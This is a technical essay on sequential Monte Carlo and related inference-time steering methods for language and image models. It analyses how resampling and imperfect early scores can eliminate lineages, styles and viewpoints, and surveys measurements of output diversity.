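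Jacob and colleagues divide the family tree of a run into a trunk, where all surviving particles share one history, and a crown, where their histories differ. They prove that for N particles, the expected height of the crown is at most a constant times N log N resamplings, however long the run. The proof assumes independent draws and a fixed limit on how much the weight factor can vary between particles.

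For small N, the bound is a poor guide to actual runs. If the factor can lie anywhere between 1/2 and 2, the authors' constant is 33, and the bound for sixteen particles is nearly 1,500 resamplings. They consider the constant unrealistic because it grows as the weights become more variable, even though this should make lineages merge sooner. But their simulations do support the way the bound grows with N.

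Koskela and colleagues obtain a sharper result for any fixed number n of particles sampled from the end of the run. The expected number of resamplings back to their common ancestor grows in proportion to N. With time suitably rescaled, their family tree converges to the Kingman coalescent, a standard model from population genetics, as N goes to infinity.

In this model, each pair of lineages merges at rate 1, independently of the other pairs, and only two lineages merge at a time. With k lineages left, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the next merger takes 2/(k(k − 1)) units of time on average. Adding these times from k = n down to k = 2 shows that n lineages take 2(1 − 1/n) units on average to merge into one. With equal weights, one unit corresponds to N resamplings.

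The model, used as an approximation for sixteen particles, predicts that they will all share an ancestor after about 30 resamplings. Lineages disappear fastest at the start. Sixteen shrink to four after about six resamplings, while the last two take about sixteen resamplings to merge. Rare views would therefore tend to disappear early, and two common ones could coexist for much longer.

Whether a text reaches that point depends on how often the sampler resamples. A 2,000-token essay has about thirty resampling points if the blocks are 64 tokens long, and about four if they are 512 tokens long. With sixteen particles, equal weights and independent draws at every point, two particles have different founders 14% of the time with 64-token blocks and 77% of the time with 512-token blocks.

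Koskela and colleagues make strong assumptions in their convergence proof: draws are independent, weights are bounded, and changing a particle's current state changes the probability of each next state by at most a constant factor. They also simulated a process that violates these bounds, using 8,192 particles and four resampling schemes, and the linear growth persisted. Even the time back to the common ancestor of all the particles grew linearly, which suggests that the N log N bound could be lowered to a multiple of N. In *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications*, Brown, Johansen and colleagues (2020) later proved the Kingman limit for systematic resampling and other low-variance schemes. Their main condition is that three particles share a parent much more rarely than two do.

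Text does not satisfy the assumption about states, because a particle's state is everything written so far, and a text's opening cannot change as more is written. *Genealogical processes of sequential Monte Carlo methods and other non-neutral population models* (2024) gives the intuition for a weaker requirement: particles should change fast enough that whatever gave a parent a high weight no longer matters by the next merger.

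How closely text generation follows the coalescent model probably depends on the prefix score V. The ideal V is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over all continuations, which makes the expected ratio of new V to old exactly 1 for every particle. A particle with a good opening then gets extra copies once and has no expected advantage later. If the sampler uses the raw score again at every step, a lineage with a consistently favoured style keeps its advantage, and the others are likely to disappear faster than they would through drift alone. No source cited here has tested the coalescent model on language model runs.

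### Why separate runs can still differ

All these losses occur within a run. If each run returns one text and the reward scores all views equally, they don't change how often each view is returned across runs. Every founder has the same chance of being the ancestor of the returned text, and each founder's view is an ordinary draw from the base model. The returned text therefore argues for A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, however many lineages die out.

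However, someone who asks for sixteen drafts from a single run might get sixteen for B. They could easily conclude that the model strongly leans toward B, when the agreement only reflects which founder happened to survive resampling.

When the reward does favour a view, a small N weakens its effect on the returned text. With the earlier reward of 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, soft best-of-n at β = 0.25 and N = 2 draws two candidates that both argue for A 25% of the time. In another 30% of cases, one argues for A and the other for B, and the method picks A 88% of the time. In 20% of cases, one argues for A and the other for C, and it picks A 98% of the time. Overall, it returns A 71% of the time, compared with 92% under the tilted target.

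| Candidates | A | B | C | Two users get different views | KL divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 62% | 0 |
| 2 | 71% | 23% | 6% | 44% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 85% | 14% | 2% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Unlimited (tilted target) | 92% | 7% | 1% | 15% | 0.43 |

The reason is visible in the exact formula from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*. The probability of returning a text y is p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) multiplied by the average of

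N / (exp(r(y)/β) + the sum of exp(r/β) over the other N − 1 candidates).

A text's own weight appears in the denominator, which partly offsets the advantage of a high reward. With many candidates, its contribution to the sum becomes negligible and resampling applies the full tilt. The paper also proves that, in general, the KL divergence from the target cannot shrink faster than 1/N.

Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that the pattern in the last column is general. For every N, the KL divergence of the selected text's distribution from the base model is at most the target's. The proof requires the target's divergence to be finite, but the weights can be unbounded. It assumes independent candidates and a single selection at the end, so it does not apply to a sampler that also resamples along the way.

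The same paper gives a way to estimate the shift from the weights alone. The estimate is log N minus the entropy of the normalized weights, averaged over many sets of candidates. Its expected value is at least the true divergence of the selected text and exceeds the target's divergence by less than log 2, about 0.69. In the voting example with N = 2, the expected value is 0.26, between the true divergence of 0.12 and the target's 0.43. The weights can therefore put an upper bound on how far the output has shifted across runs, but they give no information about the lineages left within a single run.

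Staying closer to the base model can produce more or less variety than the exact target, depending on which view the reward favours. If the reward gives 1 to C and 0 to A, two candidates at β = 0.25 produce shares of 29%, 37% and 34%. Two users then disagree 66% of the time, which is more often than without steering and twice as often as under the exact target. But at β = 1, the exact target for the same reward is already nearly even, so a smaller tilt would leave the views less balanced.

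### From lost lineages to lost viewpoints

In a left-to-right model the sampler never revises earlier tokens, so copies of a particle keep their shared opening to the end. If an essay opens with "Compulsory voting is a mistake", its copies will mostly defend that claim. If resampling then eliminated all the lineages with other openings, the other positions would be lost too.

This last step is an inference. Ahmadi and colleagues used diffusion language models and counted surviving lineages, distinct outputs and correct answers on mathematics and code problems. They did not examine which positions texts take.

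The strength of the effect should depend on how early a text's viewpoint or style is fixed. If an essay opens with a neutral description of the debate and takes a side only near the end, copies made during the description can still reach different conclusions. Suppose sixteen particles go through twenty resamplings, but the first fifteen happen before any text has taken a side. Only the last five can then remove views. If each particle chooses its side independently according to the base shares, two drafts from the run still disagree 45% of the time, compared with 17% when the opening determines the side. Style is probably fixed earlier than viewpoint in many texts, since tone and format are often visible from the first lines.

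In other applications, statisticians can repair path degeneracy after the run. Backward sampling, which Olsson and Rydén refine, starts from a final particle and redraws its past one step at a time, choosing from all the particles that existed at each earlier step, including those with no surviving descendants. This works well when the next state depends only on the current one, as in tracking a moving object. In a text, each token depends on everything before it, so a replacement opening would have to fit all the sentences that already follow, and an opening against compulsory voting will rarely fit an essay that defends it.

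## How scoring unfinished text discards alternatives early

Resampling can lose a view by chance even when all weights are equal, or because of a misleading score. The sampler copies and drops particles while the texts are unfinished, so it has to score them by estimating their final reward. If that estimate is too low for a kind of text that takes longer to show its quality, the sampler may drop it before the final reward can correct the error.

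### The ideal score and its substitutes

The ideal score V*(x) for a prefix x, the text written so far, is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over everything the base model might write next. Multiplying its logarithm by β puts it on the same scale as the reward. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that the result is a soft value function, which in reinforcement learning measures how promising a situation is.

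The soft value weights rare high-reward endings more heavily than an ordinary average does. Suppose one prefix leads to a reward of 1 in 10% of its completions and 0 in the rest, while another always leads to a reward of 0.4. Their average rewards are 0.1 and 0.4, but at β = 0.25 their soft values are 0.46 and 0.40, so the first prefix ranks higher under the ideal score.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, with the ideal score, the sampler's target distribution in each round matches the distribution of openings in the tilted target. If 20% of the finished texts in the tilted target begin with a historical introduction, such introductions should hold 20% of the weight while the texts are being written, so a view does not lose weight because the text presenting it starts slowly.

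Computing the score exactly would require going through every possible completion. With only ten plausible tokens at each position, a text with 100 tokens to go has 10^100 completions. Estimating the score from a sample of completions also takes a lot of computation, because the sampler would have to finish many texts for every particle in every round. The estimate is also unreliable at small β, where a few rare completions with high rewards can dominate the average and a small sample may miss them.

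In mathematics, the usual substitute for the ideal score is a process reward model, which estimates how likely a partial solution is to end correctly. When the final reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a perfect estimate ranks prefixes in the same order as the ideal score. When rewards are graded, as with essay quality, a model that predicts the average reward can rank prefixes in the wrong order, as in the example with 0.1 and 0.4.

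Another substitute is a learned twist function, a neural network trained to approximate V*. Wang and colleagues train theirs in rounds. In each round, they run the sampler with the current twist and give each generated text a weight that corrects for the gap between its probability under the sampler and its probability under the target. They then flatten these weights so that the next sampler stays close to the current one, and fit the twist to the reweighted texts. The twist also changes which continuations the model proposes, so fewer particles end up with text that is unlikely under the target. If the twist were exact, all the weights would be equal and resampling would be unnecessary.

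A better twist does not necessarily increase variety. Wang and colleagues steered a diffusion language model towards fluent text and measured the share of two-word sequences that were distinct. The share was 0.92 without steering, 0.83 with an ordinary particle method and 0.77 with the learned twist, which also produced the most fluent text. The twist may not explain all of the difference between the two steered results, because only the twisted sampler's reward included grammar. Still, a sampler that gets closer to a narrow target will produce narrower output. The counts measure wording, so they do not show whether viewpoints or styles disappeared.

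### A view that needs a long set-up

Suppose that in the compulsory voting example, sixteen particles remain after the first round: eight argue for view A, five for B and three for C. The case for C needs a long historical introduction whose point becomes clear only in the conclusion. A scorer that judges the unfinished text gives the openings for A and B 0.8 and those for C 0.3. When the texts are finished, A and B still score 0.8, but C scores 1.0.

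At β = 0.25, an opening for C should have about 2.2 times the weight of the others, because its final score will be 0.2 higher. Instead, it has about one seventh of their weight. The table shows what happens if the sampler resamples at this point with independent draws.

| Score used for the openings | C's share of the weight | Chance that all texts for C vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all | 19% | 4% |
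| Ideal score | 34% | 0.1% |
| Score of the text so far | 3% | 61% |

With 64 particles in the same proportions, the last figure falls to 14%.

If C survives, the weight rule corrects for the early mistake, because a particle whose score rises from 0.3 to 1.0 has its weight multiplied by about 16. If the texts finish in the next round, a single surviving copy for C holds 52% of the final weight. But this correction can't bring C back in the 61% of runs that have already lost it. Over many runs, the sampler returns a text for C about 22% of the time, compared with 34% if it resampled the same sixteen texts only at the end.

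A misleading early score reduces variety within a run and also makes C rarer across runs. The chance loss of lineages, by contrast, leaves the shares of the views across runs unchanged when the reward is neutral.

Some samplers weight texts by the current score in every round without dividing by the previous one. If C still scores 0.3 at a second resampling, such a sampler penalizes it twice, and only about 6% of runs still contain a text for C.

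### Entropic particle filtering

*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* looks for this problem in mathematical reasoning. It takes 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 MATH500 problems and estimates by sampling how often each would end correctly. The process reward model's scores are consistently higher than these success rates, and a weaker reward model overestimates them even more.

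One explanation for collapse is that overconfident early scores make the weights very uneven. This lowers the effective sample size (ESS), and resampling then fills the run with copies of a few particles. On problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, the variance of the weights rose quickly in the early steps. On AIME 2025, accuracy was higher where the ESS was higher.

However, collapse requires scores that differ too much between particles, not just scores that are too high. If every score is too high by the same factor, the factor cancels when the sampler normalizes the weights. Comparing scores with success rates doesn't by itself show that the scores differ too much, so the measurements of weight variance are more direct evidence.

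The proposed sampler, entropic particle filtering, changes the resampling weights in the early part of a run. After each step it computes the ESS, and if this is below half of N, it raises the temperature of the resampling distribution to

(N / ESS) × (1 − t/T),

where t is the current step and T the maximum number of steps. It then raises each weight to the power of 1 divided by this temperature, normalizes again and resamples. The more uneven the weights and the earlier the step, the flatter the result. A floor of 1 on the temperature ensures that the adjustment never makes the weights more uneven. The authors call this entropic annealing and use it for the first half of the steps.

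The paper gives an example of four particles with weights 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, which have an effective sample size (ESS) of 1.08. A tenth of the way through the run, a temperature of 3.3 flattens the weights to 0.55, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.14. Under the sampler's systematic resampling, the original weights would make all four new particles copies of the first one 84% of the time. With the flattened weights, the first particle gets two or three copies, so at least one alternative always survives.

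The optional second part, look-ahead modulation, is meant to estimate how a particle will develop. For each particle, the model writes one further step, and the process reward model scores the result. The sampler multiplies the particle's weight by this score and discards the extra step before resampling. According to the paper's slides, the look-ahead is active in only 10–12% of the steps. It helps if one more step is enough to show that a text is promising, but a historical introduction that takes three steps to reach its point would still look weak.

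The next table gives the percentage of AIME problems solved, averaged over budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles and over five runs.

| Model | Problems | Ordinary particle filter | With annealing | With annealing and look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 9.0 | 11.2 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 4.5 | 7.3 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 21.0 | not reported |
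| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2025 | 19.8 | 25.1 | not reported |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AIME 2024 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AIME 2025 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

Annealing helped in six of the eight comparisons and slightly hurt in two. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. On easier benchmarks, the effect ranged from a gain of six points (Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH500, from 60.3% to 66.3%) to a loss of half a point (Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K). Some of the improvement may come from a difference in resampling method, because in the paper's pseudocode the ordinary filter draws its copies independently, while the entropic one resamples systematically.

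The abstract also reports a relative gain of up to 50% in "task reward", which the paper uses to measure the search and reports separately from accuracy. On AIME 2025 with Qwen3-1.7B, this gain fell from 50% at the smallest budget to 8% at the largest. The authors therefore say that the method helps most with few particles. Their accuracy results support this less clearly. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with annealing at two and four particles, but better at 16 and 32.

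Two observations fit the idea that some solutions need a long set-up. With annealing, the average score per step was lower than the ordinary filter's for roughly the first 50 or 60 steps and higher afterwards. The ordinary filter also tended to produce short answers, while the entropic filter produced both short and much longer ones. On one AIME problem about a rotated parabola, the ordinary filter settled on a wrong 3,200-token solution, and the entropic filter found a correct one of 5,400 tokens.

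All of the benchmarks have correct answers, including the two smaller tests in finance and chemistry. Across six responses per AIME problem, annealing tended to increase differences in vocabulary and in meaning, as measured by sentence embeddings. But mathematical solutions can differ in both ways without expressing different outlooks.

Annealing works on weights, so an operator could use it with a reward for essays, but it would not protect C in the voting example. The thirteen particles for A and B have equal weights, so the ESS is 13.8 out of 16, far above the threshold, and the temperature stays at 1. The entropic filter still resamples at every step, and with these weights it would lose C at least half the time. A sampler that resamples only when the ESS is below 8 would not resample here and would keep C for the moment. The paper acknowledges that its method can reduce overconfidence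 but can't repair a consistently inaccurate signal.

### When sequential Monte Carlo samples accurately

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, ask how many particles a sampler needs when its scorer is imperfect. They measure error by total variation distance, which here is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a run returns a text in the set and the set's probability under the target distribution. If the distance is 0.05, any view's share across runs is within five percentage points of its share under the target. The theorem therefore applies to viewpoints and styles as well as correct answers, but it does not cover variety within a run.

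Their guarantee rests on two conditions. First, no single step may raise the ideal score V* by more than a factor C_act. A text violates this if one unlikely sentence turns a hopeless opening into an excellent one. Second, the distribution that the actual scorer implies for unfinished texts must stay close to the ideal one at every step. The measure of closeness is the chi-squared divergence, which becomes large when the scorer gives very little weight to prefixes that are common in the target. If it never exceeds C_χ, the error for a text of H steps is at most

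√(H² × C_act × (C_χ + 1) / N).

In the voting example, the low early score for C produces a divergence of about 3.3, so the formula requires 4.3 times as many particles as it would with a perfect scorer. But the formula is very conservative. For 30 steps, C_act = 2 and a perfect scorer, it requires 180,000 particles to guarantee an error below 0.1. Golowich and colleagues note that the samplers in their experiments still used the scores effectively, even though the divergences were much larger than the number of particles.

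The paper proves that even with a perfect scorer, ordinary sequential Monte Carlo can need a number of particles that grows at least as fast as the square root of the text's length, H. This is because the sampler normalizes the weights, so whether one particle survives depends on which others are in the run. The paper's alternative method picks a random survivor, extends it and accepts the extension with a probability proportional to the ratio of the new score to the old, repeating this until it has N particles. With a nearly perfect scorer, this method needs only a fixed number of particles for texts of any length.

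A further theorem covers all myopic methods, which choose each step's survivors without using scores from later steps. If the scorer is always within a factor of e³ (about 20) of the ideal score, no myopic method with at most log H / (4 log log H) particles can guarantee reasonable coverage of the target for all long texts. In the worst case, a set of texts that makes up half of the target's probability almost disappears from the output, so even a majority view could in principle be lost.

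This limit has little practical effect, because for H = 2,000 the formula gives less than one particle. It matters because it shows that a scorer can be moderately accurate everywhere and still mislead any method that doesn't look ahead. The theorem doesn't apply to look-ahead modulation, because that method uses a score from the next step, but the proof doesn't imply that one step is enough.

### A test with writing styles

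In the same paper, Golowich and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B for a short story, for instance about a dragon negotiating peace with the last human kingdom. They built 50 scorers, each of which initially favoured a different style, such as a news article. This bias faded to zero by the last of the 64 tokens, so the scorers were correct for finished text.

With 32 particles, the final output deviated from the target, and more so when the early scores were less accurate. The final reward was correct in every case, so the deviation came from scoring unfinished text. In a related test, the error shrank as the number of particles grew from 2 to 128.

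This is direct evidence that early scores can distort more than mathematical accuracy. The evidence is limited because the texts were very short and the researchers measured the error by the average probability the model assigns to the output under different prompts. They did not count how many styles remained in a run or vary the opinions expressed.

### Better accuracy from a less faithful sampler

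The same authors took ten math problems from MATH500 and varied how sharply the process reward model distinguished good partial solutions from bad ones. Sharper scores often moved the sampler further from the ideal distribution but increased the share of correct answers. The authors suspect that sharp scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also drop some kinds of correct solution.

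Someone who needs one correct answer is no worse off when a sampler discards the other correct solutions, but a pluralist would object if it discarded defensible positions on compulsory voting. A developer who tunes a sampler for accuracy on mathematics may therefore choose settings that eliminate viewpoints when the same sampler writes essays.

The result also seems to conflict with entropic particle filtering, where flatter early weights usually increased accuracy. But Golowich and colleagues changed the sharpness throughout the run and scored a random final particle, while the entropic filter flattens the weights only in the first half and returns the particle with the best score. Its largest gains were on AIME, whose solutions take many more steps than MATH500 solutions. Flattening may help mainly when the outcome is hard to predict from early steps, but nobody has compared the two methods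 on the same problems.

### Resampling by the model's own confidence

Process reward models exist for few subjects outside mathematics. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward model with the language model's own entropy, which is low when most of the probability falls on a few possible next tokens. Its intrinsic particle filter computes the entropy of each particle's latest 128 tokens and copies the particles with the lowest values.

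Entropy has no fixed scale, so one particle could easily take nearly all the weight. A brief drop in entropy might then fill the run with copies of a flawed text. To prevent this, the method subtracts the average entropy of all particles from each particle's entropy and divides by the standard deviation before computing the weights. With sixteen particles, this limits any single particle to about 81% of the weight. The paper also describes a check for runs that are about to collapse.

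Rescaling the entropies shrinks large differences, but has the drawback of stretching small ones. If eight particles have slightly lower entropy than the other eight, each of them gets 7.4 times the weight of each of the others, however small the difference. The paper calls the weights heuristic, and the sampler has no exact target distribution.

On the hardest quarter of the AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the particle filter raised the average success rate of a single answer by 6.1 percentage points over independent sampling. Majority voting gained more on AIME 2026, rising from 3.6% to 17.9%, partly because the particles converge on the same reasoning. This agreement is useful in a mathematics contest, but if sixteen essays agreed for the same reason, readers would not see the other positions.

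Giannone and colleagues also tested open-ended answers to 100 medical questions from HealthBench-Hard. A larger medical model graded the answers against expert rubrics, and the filter's average score was 8.7% higher than that of a single unsteered answer. This shows that the method can improve text that has no single correct wording. However, the rubrics give points for required content, so a higher score does not mean that more viewpoints survived. Selecting for confidence might favour conventional positions if the model is more confident when it repeats a common argument, but they did not test this.

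One of their examples, from a related method, suggests that a run can still end with few distinct texts. The method gives a second copy of the model a hint and favours particles on which both copies agree. On one AIME problem, 32 independent solutions gave fifteen different answers, one of them correct. The guided run's eight particles gave two different answers and, judging by their identical lengths and entropy values, included only three distinct texts. One text appeared five times, and another, which had the correct answer, appeared twice. The run was therefore more accurate than independent sampling, even though most of its particles were duplicates.

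## What measurements show about variety before and after steering

The guided run on the AIME problem ended with eight particles but only three distinct texts. Counting exact duplicates is easy, but it treats two essays that differ by one comma as entirely different. Researchers therefore use finer measures that each capture a different kind of variety, and whether a study finds a loss often depends on which measure it uses.

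### Measures of wording, meaning and viewpoint

The measures that need the least computation count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. The share of distinct n-grams in a set of texts is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. "Voting should be compulsory" and "Voting should not be compulsory" contradict each other, but they share so much wording that only five different two-word sequences appear among their seven. Replacing the second sentence with "Everyone ought to cast a ballot by law", which agrees with the first, gives ten two-word sequences, all different.

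Counts of different four-token sequences detect exact copies well. A text of 32 tokens contains 29 overlapping sequences of four tokens. Sixteen copies of it still contain only 29 different sequences, while sixteen unrelated texts can contain 464. But changing every fourth token of a copy removes every shared sequence of four, so near-copies can be counted as different texts.

The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as texts get longer, because long texts repeat common words. If a reward favours long answers, the ratio can drop even when the content stays just as varied.

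Embedding distance measures how much outputs differ in content. A neural network turns each text or image into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that items with similar content get similar numbers. Researchers then average the distance between embeddings over all pairs. Paraphrases get similar embeddings even when they share no n-grams, but texts that take opposite positions can too. An essay for compulsory voting and an essay against it share a topic, much of their vocabulary and often their structure, and a general-purpose embedding reflects all of these as well as the position.

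The distance can also rise because the outputs get worse. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested Universal Guidance, which steers an image model by following the gradient of the reward. It raised the average distance between images for the same prompt from 0.313 to 0.461, but the score for showing the objects, colours and positions in the prompt fell from 0.426 to 0.364. *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong guidance of this type produces unnatural images, so some of the added distance probably came from defects. Garbled words in text would inflate an n-gram count in the same way.

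Another way to measure variety is to sort answers into groups that serve a reader in the same way and count the groups, as GX-Chen and colleagues did with ten chatbot answers per prompt. The count depends on the number of answers, so comparisons are fair only between sets of the same size. In the voting example, with base shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, four independent answers contain 2.3 different views on average and ten contain 2.9. The count also ignores proportions. Nine answers for A and one for B make two groups, as do five for each, but the effective number of views distinguishes the two cases.

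To measure viewpoints directly, someone has to label the position each text takes. Human raters can do this, and so can a language model whose labels agree with theirs. The raters should not know which texts come from a steered model, because knowing could influence their labels. The list of positions needs a category for texts that describe the debate without taking a side, and another for positions nobody anticipated.

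The next table shows what each measure would probably report for five made-up sets of sixteen drafts on compulsory voting.

| Sixteen drafts | Distinct 4-grams | Embedding distance | Viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of one essay | very few | zero | 1 |
| Paraphrases of one argument for A | many | low | 1 |
| Sixteen different arguments for A | many | moderate | 1 |
| One template, half for A and half for B | few | low | 2 |
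| Essays for A with many garbled words | many | high | 1 |

The third and fourth rows matter most for value pluralism. Both automatic measures would rank the set with one viewpoint above the set with two.

### How much variety there is to select from

Resampling selects from what the model proposes, so a model with little variety limits the variety of the result before any reward is applied. In the chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, ten answers from Qwen3-1.7B fell into about four kinds before the researchers trained the model with a reward.

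Suppose a model argues for A 90% of the time, for B 8% and for C 2%. Two people who each ask once get different views 18% of the time, compared with 62% in the original example. Sixteen independent drafts include at least one for C only 28% of the time. Best-of-4 can return C at most 7.8% of the time, however strongly the reward favours it, because that is how often at least one of the four candidates argues for C. Raising this limit to 50% requires 35 candidates.

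SMC can exceed the ceiling if a text's opening shows that the text is heading towards C, because SMC can then copy that opening and generate several continuations. The model still has to write such an opening in at least one particle.

Steering can also look harmless when the starting model's outputs vary little. If two users already agree 82% of the time, there is little disagreement left for steering to remove, so measurements before and after will differ only slightly. The same reward might remove far more disagreement from a model with more varied outputs.

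A watermark can remove all variety from a model's responses to a prompt. Watermarks are statistical patterns in word choice that let a detector recognize machine-written text. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) wanted to use best-of-n on watermarked models. One scheme, the Gumbel watermark, derives its random numbers from a secret key and the preceding words. It leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all keys, but with a fixed key the same prompt produces the same text every time, so best-of-n would choose among n identical candidates.

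Verma and colleagues therefore added a random draw to the scheme. In their analysis, the draw raises the probability of tokens that were below 50% and lowers the probability of those above 50%, by up to about eight percentage points. Selection by reward became useful only after they had restored some variety by other means.

SMC also needs randomness after it copies a particle, or the copies will never diverge. Image diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, illustrate this. The DDPM sampler adds fresh noise along the way, while DDIM, as Kim, Kim and colleagues ran it, follows a fixed path from the starting noise. They gave each method four particles and recorded the reward of the best final image.

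| Image model | Sampler | Independent images | SMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | fresh noise | 0.742 | 0.826 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | fixed path | 0.682 | 0.636 |
| SDXL | fresh noise | 1.228 | 1.264 |
| SDXL | fixed path | 1.140 | 1.093 |

Resampling improved the best image when the sampler added noise and made it worse when the sampler added none. This is probably because, without noise, two copies of an unfinished image end up identical, so resampling replaces an alternative with a duplicate and gains nothing. Similarly, if a language model almost always continues a given opening in the same way, copies of that opening would become near-duplicates even if the sampler made them early in generation.

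### More resampling and fewer distinct word sequences

In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how resampling affects variety in text. They gave LLaDA, a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters, a single prompt asking for a creative story of exactly three sentences, whose first words should start with A, B and C. The stories were 32 tokens long. A program gave one third of a point for each correct first letter, and a small neural network predicted the final reward of unfinished stories.

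They set β to 0.1, so a story with all three letters right gets 28 times the weight of one with only two right. They varied the number of particles and the ESS threshold, and ran SMC five times at each setting. A higher threshold makes resampling more frequent.

With the number of particles fixed, a higher threshold increased the average reward but reduced the number of distinct 4-grams in the final texts. Madhow and colleagues conclude that a run reliably produces only one good text, or a few at best, no matter how many particles it uses.

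The reward itself probably explains little of this loss. Without steering, 52% of the stories already had all three letters right. These stories have equal rewards, so the tilted target doesn't change their relative probabilities. Even a target limited to perfect stories would include all of them. Most of the repetition therefore probably comes from copying.

The rise in reward depends partly on how the reward is averaged. The reported figure is the mean over all final particles, ignoring their remaining weights. If the threshold is so low that the sampler never resamples, the particles are ordinary unsteered stories with ordinary rewards, even though the weights identify the best ones. Someone who wants a single story could use the weights to pick one and avoid copying altogether, since four independent stories include a perfect one 95% of the time. The trade-off between reward and variety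 affects someone who wants all the stories in a run to be good, because resampling raises the average reward by repeating the successful ones.

Such a user could instead draw each story separately. The same paper tests rejection sampling, which proposes the next step of a story, accepts it with a probability that rises with the predicted reward, and otherwise tries again. Each story has its own history, so none can displace the others. The paper's own method speeds this up by learning what score to expect at each step, so it rejects fewer proposals.

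| Method | Average reward | Perfect stories | Computation relative to no steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.766 | 52% | 1 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 75% | 2 |
| Rejection sampling, β = 0.1 | 0.923 | 83% | 12.6 |
| Learned baselines, β = 0.1 | 0.917 | 82% | 1.6 |

The paper also compares how often each method produces each reward. By this measure, the learned baselines came closer to rejection sampling than SMC did for every number of particles and every threshold, so SMC did not trade variety for greater accuracy. But no sampler reached the exact tilted target, which at β = 0.1 would consist of at least 97% perfect stories, given the unsteered model's scores. Rejection sampling's shortfall suggests errors in the network that predicts the reward.

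The experiment shows that resampling can reduce variety of wording within a run, but it covers one prompt, very short texts and a reward based on first letters. The stories do not argue for anything, so their 4-grams cannot show how resampling would affect viewpoints. The sampling temperature, which is separate from β, was unusually high at 1.12. A temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a higher T makes unlikely tokens more common. Verma and colleagues used 1.0 and note that deployed systems often use about 0.7. If a single token decided the view in the voting example, the shares of A, B and C would be 48%, 31% and 21% at 1.12, but 57%, 28% and 15% at 0.7. LLaDA therefore started with more varied text than people usually get from a chatbot.

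### Four images from one prompt

The image studies measured the loss. Kim, Kim and colleagues generated four images for each of 553 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and averaged the results over three random seeds. They used ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, as the reward and measured diversity as the average embedding distance between images for the same prompt.

| Method | Average reward | Prompt accuracy | Diversity |
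|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −0.001 | 0.426 | 0.313 |
| Universal Guidance | 0.271 | 0.364 | 0.461 |
| DATE | 0.382 | 0.450 | 0.327 |
| LiDAR | 0.394 | 0.473 | 0.280 |
| Best-of-N Guidance | 0.506 | 0.511 | 0.224 |
| SMC | 0.641 | 0.517 | 0.155 |

SMC had the highest reward and the lowest diversity, about half that of the unsteered model. This is roughly the diversity of a set of four images in which three are identical and one is different. Suppose that any two different images are 0.313 apart and copies are 0 apart. Only three of the set's six pairs would have any distance between them, so the average would be 0.157. A set of two images, each appearing twice, would average 0.209. The example only illustrates scale, because real copies can diverge after resampling and different images can become more alike.

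Kim, Shin and colleagues found an even greater loss of diversity with a simpler version of SMC, which resampled every 20 steps even when the weights were nearly equal. Its diversity was 0.090. Adaptive resampling, which waits until the weights are uneven, raised diversity to 0.156, almost exactly the value in the table, which also came from adaptive resampling. The researchers describe the four images from a run as "nearly identical" and unsuitable for a service that offers users several options.

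Their alternative, LiDAR, first makes a set of rough images in a few steps and scores them. It then pulls each final image towards the high-scoring ones, without copying any images. At some steps, Best-of-N Guidance predicts how each unfinished image will turn out, picks the one with the highest predicted reward and pulls the others towards it, so it needs no rough images.

Copying accounts for only part of the difference in diversity between the rows of the table, because the methods also differ in how strongly they steer. Kim, Kim and colleagues varied the number of steps at which Best-of-N Guidance acts. With 25 steps and a weaker pull, it reached the same reward as SMC, 0.641, and its diversity fell to 0.176. At equal reward, the diversity gap between the two methods is therefore 0.021, compared with 0.069 in the table.

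This comparison doesn't show how much variety the reward removes on its own, because pulling every image towards one leader also makes the images similar. A cleaner control would be to run best-of-4 four separate times and compare the four winners. Their average reward would be about 0.74, higher than SMC's. Since no image would be copied or pulled towards another, the distance between the winners would measure the effect of the reward alone. This control would require generating sixteen images instead of four.

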